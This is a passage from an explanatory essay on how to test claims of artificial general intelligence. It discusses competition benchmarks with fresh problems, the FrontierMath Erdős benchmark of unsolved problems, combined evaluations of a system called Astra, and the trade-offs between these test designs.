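The drawback is that nobody can repeat a test under the original conditions. Sculley and colleagues accept this, and want researchers to repeat the procedure with new problems instead. Scores from different rounds are then hard to compare, because a rise from 60% to 80% might mean only that the second set was easier. Running an older, frozen model on each new set would help show whether scores rose because the models were better or because the problems were easier.

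New problems can still contain clues to their answers, as has happened in Kaggle's own competitions. For a competition on finding artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers processed the files in order of the correct answer and forgot to reset the timestamps, so competitors could make predictions from the file dates. The organisers had also created the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the real background, which left a tiny statistical difference that was enough to tell the two apart. In a competition on predicting earthquakes, some teams found a research paper that described the test data.

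Having thousands of competitors helps expose such flaws, but only if the competitors report them or the organisers study the winning entries.

Sampling is the larger problem for a claim of AGI, because an objective scoring rule is easy to write for a forecast or a mathematical answer, but not for a good lesson or a fair settlement between neighbours. Many competitions also have few problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad has six, and a perfect result on six problems is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Ranking AI systems against each other is also not enough, because the winner may still be far below human level. The organisers would need skilled people to enter under the same conditions.

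Some evidence suggests that competition results hold up on fresh data. Sculley and colleagues cite a study of Kaggle competitions in which public leaderboard rankings predicted rankings on hidden data well, even with many thousands of teams. But the public and hidden data in each competition came from the same task, so the study does not show that winning one competition predicts success at other tasks.

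### Problems that nobody has solved

A developer cannot train a model on the answer to an unsolved problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still listed as open on a website that tracks them, selecting for mathematical interest and difficulty. The AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

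Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives each model one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch published the benchmark on 1 September, two days before Astra's release. Five systems took the test, and Astra scored 3% (2 of 68 problems).

Solving even two problems that mathematicians had failed to solve is impressive and hard to explain as memorisation. A model may have read useful partial results, but so has any mathematician working on the problem. The fixed budget also makes the result easier to interpret than a company's announcement of a success, because readers can see how often the system failed.

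The 66 failures are almost no evidence against AGI, because a well-educated adult would be expected to solve none of the problems, and most professional mathematicians would be expected to solve none within 72 hours. The benchmark helps measure how far AI has surpassed ordinary human ability in one field, but no score on it corresponds to human-level general ability.

The protection against leaks also weakens as problems are solved. By late October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, with or without AI. All the models Epoch had tested by then had knowledge cutoffs of June or earlier, before any of these solutions, so their scores were still sound. A later model might have been trained on the 17 solutions, leaving only 51 problems that were certainly new to it. A model with web access during the test could also look up the solutions.

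The budget may also matter a lot. People and AI systems with more time or money solved a quarter of the problems within about two months, while the best system in the first official run solved 3%. Mathematicians and other AI systems contributed to the larger total, so it doesn't show that Astra would have solved more with a larger budget.

Epoch AI runs a related benchmark of open problems in which a specially written program, called a verifier, checks each proposed solution. The benchmark's main cost is mathematicians' pay, and Epoch sells access to the verifiers to help cover it. So far OpenAI is the only buyer. A developer with access to a verifier can check unlimited attempts in private and announce only the successes, even though the verifier does not contain the answer. Epoch's own runs are a useful check on such selective reporting. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies four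 runs per problem, each with up to a million tokens of output. Any report of a result has to state the number of runs, because a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem in one run has about a 34% chance of solving it at least once in four.

Unsolved problems have no answer key from which to estimate their difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* raises two questions about earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems: how significant the problems were, and how hard people had tried to solve them. Solving a problem that a hundred specialists have tried is much better evidence than solving one that nobody had worked on. Bloom's selection partly addresses these questions, but it depends on one expert's judgement.

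### Results from several systems

Every design has gaps, and one way to try to fill them is to collect results from many tests, as the AGI Society did for Astra in September 2026. It began with a 2020 survey of proposed tests, which included Turing's imitation game, the employment test (whether a machine can do people's paid jobs) and the coffee test (whether it can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen). It added newer proposals such as ARC-AGI, METR's time horizons and the ten Marcus and Brundage tasks. It described what each test evaluates and looked for published results from Astra.

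Some of the tests, including ARC-AGI-3, had been run on Astra itself. For others, the only available evidence came from different systems. The entry for the imitation game, for example, reads "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models. The society concluded that Astra had not been directly evaluated on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

Astra might pass many of the tests for which it has no result. The society's comparison depends on what others chose to run and publish, so the results it covers are not a fair sample of what Astra can do. OpenAI, for instance, had left out GDPval.

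The society also warns that when several systems together demonstrate a set of abilities, no single system necessarily has them all. In the Navier–Stokes case, Astra can be credited only with formalising and verifying the proof. Similarly, a self-driving car, a mathematical model and a game-playing agent could together pass a long list of tests even if none of them passed more than a third of the list.

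A company can connect several models and sell them as one system, since the definitions of AGI do not require a single set of weights. The combined system then has to take every test itself, with the same components available each time and no person choosing between them. Deciding which component to use on a new problem is part of general ability, and adding up separate results does not test it.

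### What each design gives up

The designs have different weaknesses, so a tester can combine them to cover some of the gaps, though each still has its own drawbacks.

| Design | Clean sampling | Independence from training | Prediction beyond the test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery of ten abilities | Broad, but without physical skills and with disputed weights | Good only if testers write new questions | Not established | Subjective weights and marking |
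| Ten hard tasks | Varied, but with a pass mark above ordinary human level | Fair: the tasks are public, but most of the material is new | Plausible, because most tasks are close to real work | Subjective judging and expense |
| Work set by a judge | Good for computer work if testers draw many jobs at random | Strong on first use | Plausible for desk jobs, unknown over months | Expense, and secrecy until the test |
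| Competition with new problems | Limited to work with an objective score | Strong if the problems are new and do not reveal their answers | Some evidence for rankings on the same task | Narrowness, and a constant supply of secret problems |
| Unsolved problems | Very narrow, and far above ordinary human level | Strong until someone publishes a solution | Unknown outside similar research | Narrowness and experts' time |
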